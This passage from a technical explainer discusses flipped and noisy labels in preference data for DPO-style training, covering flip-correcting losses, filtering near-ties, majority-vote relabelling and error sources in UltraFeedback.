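With a weight of 1, training uses the label as given. With 1/2 it ignores the label, and with 0 it reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction contradicts the label strongly enough.

One label contains too little information to identify most flips. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, even someone who knew the true score gap d would misjudge whether it was reversed with probability 1/(1 + e^d). That is 50% for a tie, 27% for a gap of 1 and 12% for a gap of 2. When flips are rare, a label that favors the worse output is often intact. If 10% of labels are flipped and the true gap is 2, such a label is a flip only about 45% of the time.

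The experiments show this limit. In a simulation where flips occurred only on clear pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and less than 1% of the correct labels. On UltraFeedback, it flagged about 30% of the added flips and 11–13% of the other labels, and at most half of its flags were correct.

Both methods also beat DPO without added flips, and PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, so finding wrong labels cannot fully explain the steady win rates in the table. Luo and colleagues measured those corrections on the final model, which may already have fitted many wrong labels, so the corrections could have been more accurate earlier in training. Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.731 for separating flipped from unflipped pairs in one of their tests. The methods may also work partly by preventing overfitting in general. In both papers, a single reward model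 judged most of the outputs.

Cho and colleagues also tested random flips with 80 prompts from the Vicuna set. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on clean labels was 66.9% with 5% flips and 61.9% with 30%, while flip correction fell from 49.4% to 26.9%. With so few prompts, the ranking of methods with similar scores is uncertain. Another method, ROPO, scored ten points higher with 20% flips than with 10%, but the extra wrong labels are unlikely to have caused the improvement.

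Using the model as evidence risks *self-confirmation*. If the model has learned early in training that longer answers win, a correct label favoring a shorter answer will look like a flip, and reversing it would strengthen the bias. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared by the model and its reference could make the method err.

### Dropping near-ties

A simpler remedy is to train only on pairs with a clear winner. This assumes that most wrong labels occur on nearly tied pairs and that the developer can tell which pairs those are.

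For pairs derived from scores, the benefit of filtering by score gap depends on the noise. If the noise equals the spread in quality, keeping only the 32% of random pairs with the widest score gaps raises label accuracy from 75% to 92%. If the noise is three times the spread, the same filter raises it only from 60% to 69%, because most wide gaps come from noise.

Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped when the wrong labels were mostly in near-ties, but not when they were equally common in close and clear pairs. Results were best when they kept only pairs in which the better response had at least about an 80% chance of winning, which removed more than half the data. A threshold of 99% removed too much data and made the models worse.

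Their filter used the scores that defined the right answers in the experiment, so it could identify exactly which pairs were close. Real developers don't have such scores. A filter based on noisy scores would tend to keep pairs whose score gaps are inflated by noise. If the scorer favours length, the filter will also tend to keep pairs that differ greatly in length, which concentrates the systematic error in the remaining data.

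Dropping near-ties also removes the evidence for fine distinctions. A model trained only on pairs of correct and incorrect answers may learn little about which of two correct answers explains the solution better. This matters more as models improve, because fewer of their answers contain obvious mistakes. Close pairs are already common. Sun and colleagues found that two randomly chosen responses to a prompt differed by about as much as the two middle-ranked responses out of ten.

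A developer can instead keep the close pairs and give them graded labels, as Liu and colleagues recommend. Graded labels limit how much each close pair influences the model, but they do not correct a bias.

### Repeated labelling

Several independent labels for the same pair can correct mistakes without a formula for the loss. The table gives the chance that a majority vote is wrong:

| One label | Three labels | Five labels |
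|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% |

Taking a majority vote works well when judges occasionally mislabel a clear pair, but five votes hardly help with a near-tie, and no number of votes removes a bias the judges share. Training on the fraction of votes for each option, instead of the majority label, preserves the difference between a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote.

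Labeling new pairs can be a better use of a fixed budget than labeling the same pairs repeatedly. Suppose a developer can afford 30,000 labels and 20% of them flip at random. By Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, one label on each of 30,000 pairs is worth about 10,800 clean labels. Three labels on each of 10,000 pairs, combined by majority vote, are worth about 6,300. This calculation assumes that new outputs cost nothing and that the model pools labels instead of memorizing them.

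Labeling some pairs twice is still useful for measuring the noise. If random flips occur at rate ε, two labels for a clear pair agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², which is 82% when ε is 10% and 68% when ε is 20%. A developer can relabel a few hundred clear pairs, estimate ε from the agreement rate, and use that estimate in the flip-corrected loss.

### Errors in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback's original labels are derived from an AI judge's scores, so some may already be wrong before Luo and colleagues flip any in their experiments. If 15% of the original labels were wrong at random, adding 10%, 20% and 30% flips would bring the share of wrong labels to 22%, 29% and 36%. A loss that corrects only for the added flips would then correct too little. Mistakes in the original labels could also help to explain why both pair-by-pair methods beat DPO even with no added flips.

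The common practice of pairing UltraFeedback's highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one can favor responses whose scores are inflated by noise. If four responses were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the highest score would exceed a randomly chosen other score by about 1.4σ on average.

The original scores contain some information about which pairs are close. Cho and colleagues found that their trained model showed weaker preferences on the fifth of held-out pairs with the smallest score gaps than on the fifth with the largest. Because the model had learned from labels derived from the same scores, this agreement is not independent evidence of quality.

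Labeling one of two tied responses the winner seems to harm the trained model. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose scores were equal, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. DPO treats each arbitrary winner as a real preference, while PLC-DPO can discourage large gaps between the tied responses.

A mistake in recording the scores would be harder to correct than noise. If software stored a grade of 1 as a 10, the worst response would become the preferred one by a wide margin. Dropping near-ties would not remove that pair, and softening labels according to the score gap would barely change its label.

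Developers can look for such mistakes by having people or a different AI judge directly compare a sample of pairs, including those with the widest gaps, where noise alone should rarely cause errors. For example, if noise equals the spread in quality, a derived pair with a gap of 4σ is correct about 98% of the time. Frequent errors among the widest gaps suggest a biased judge, a fault in the data, or much noisier scores than the developer assumed.
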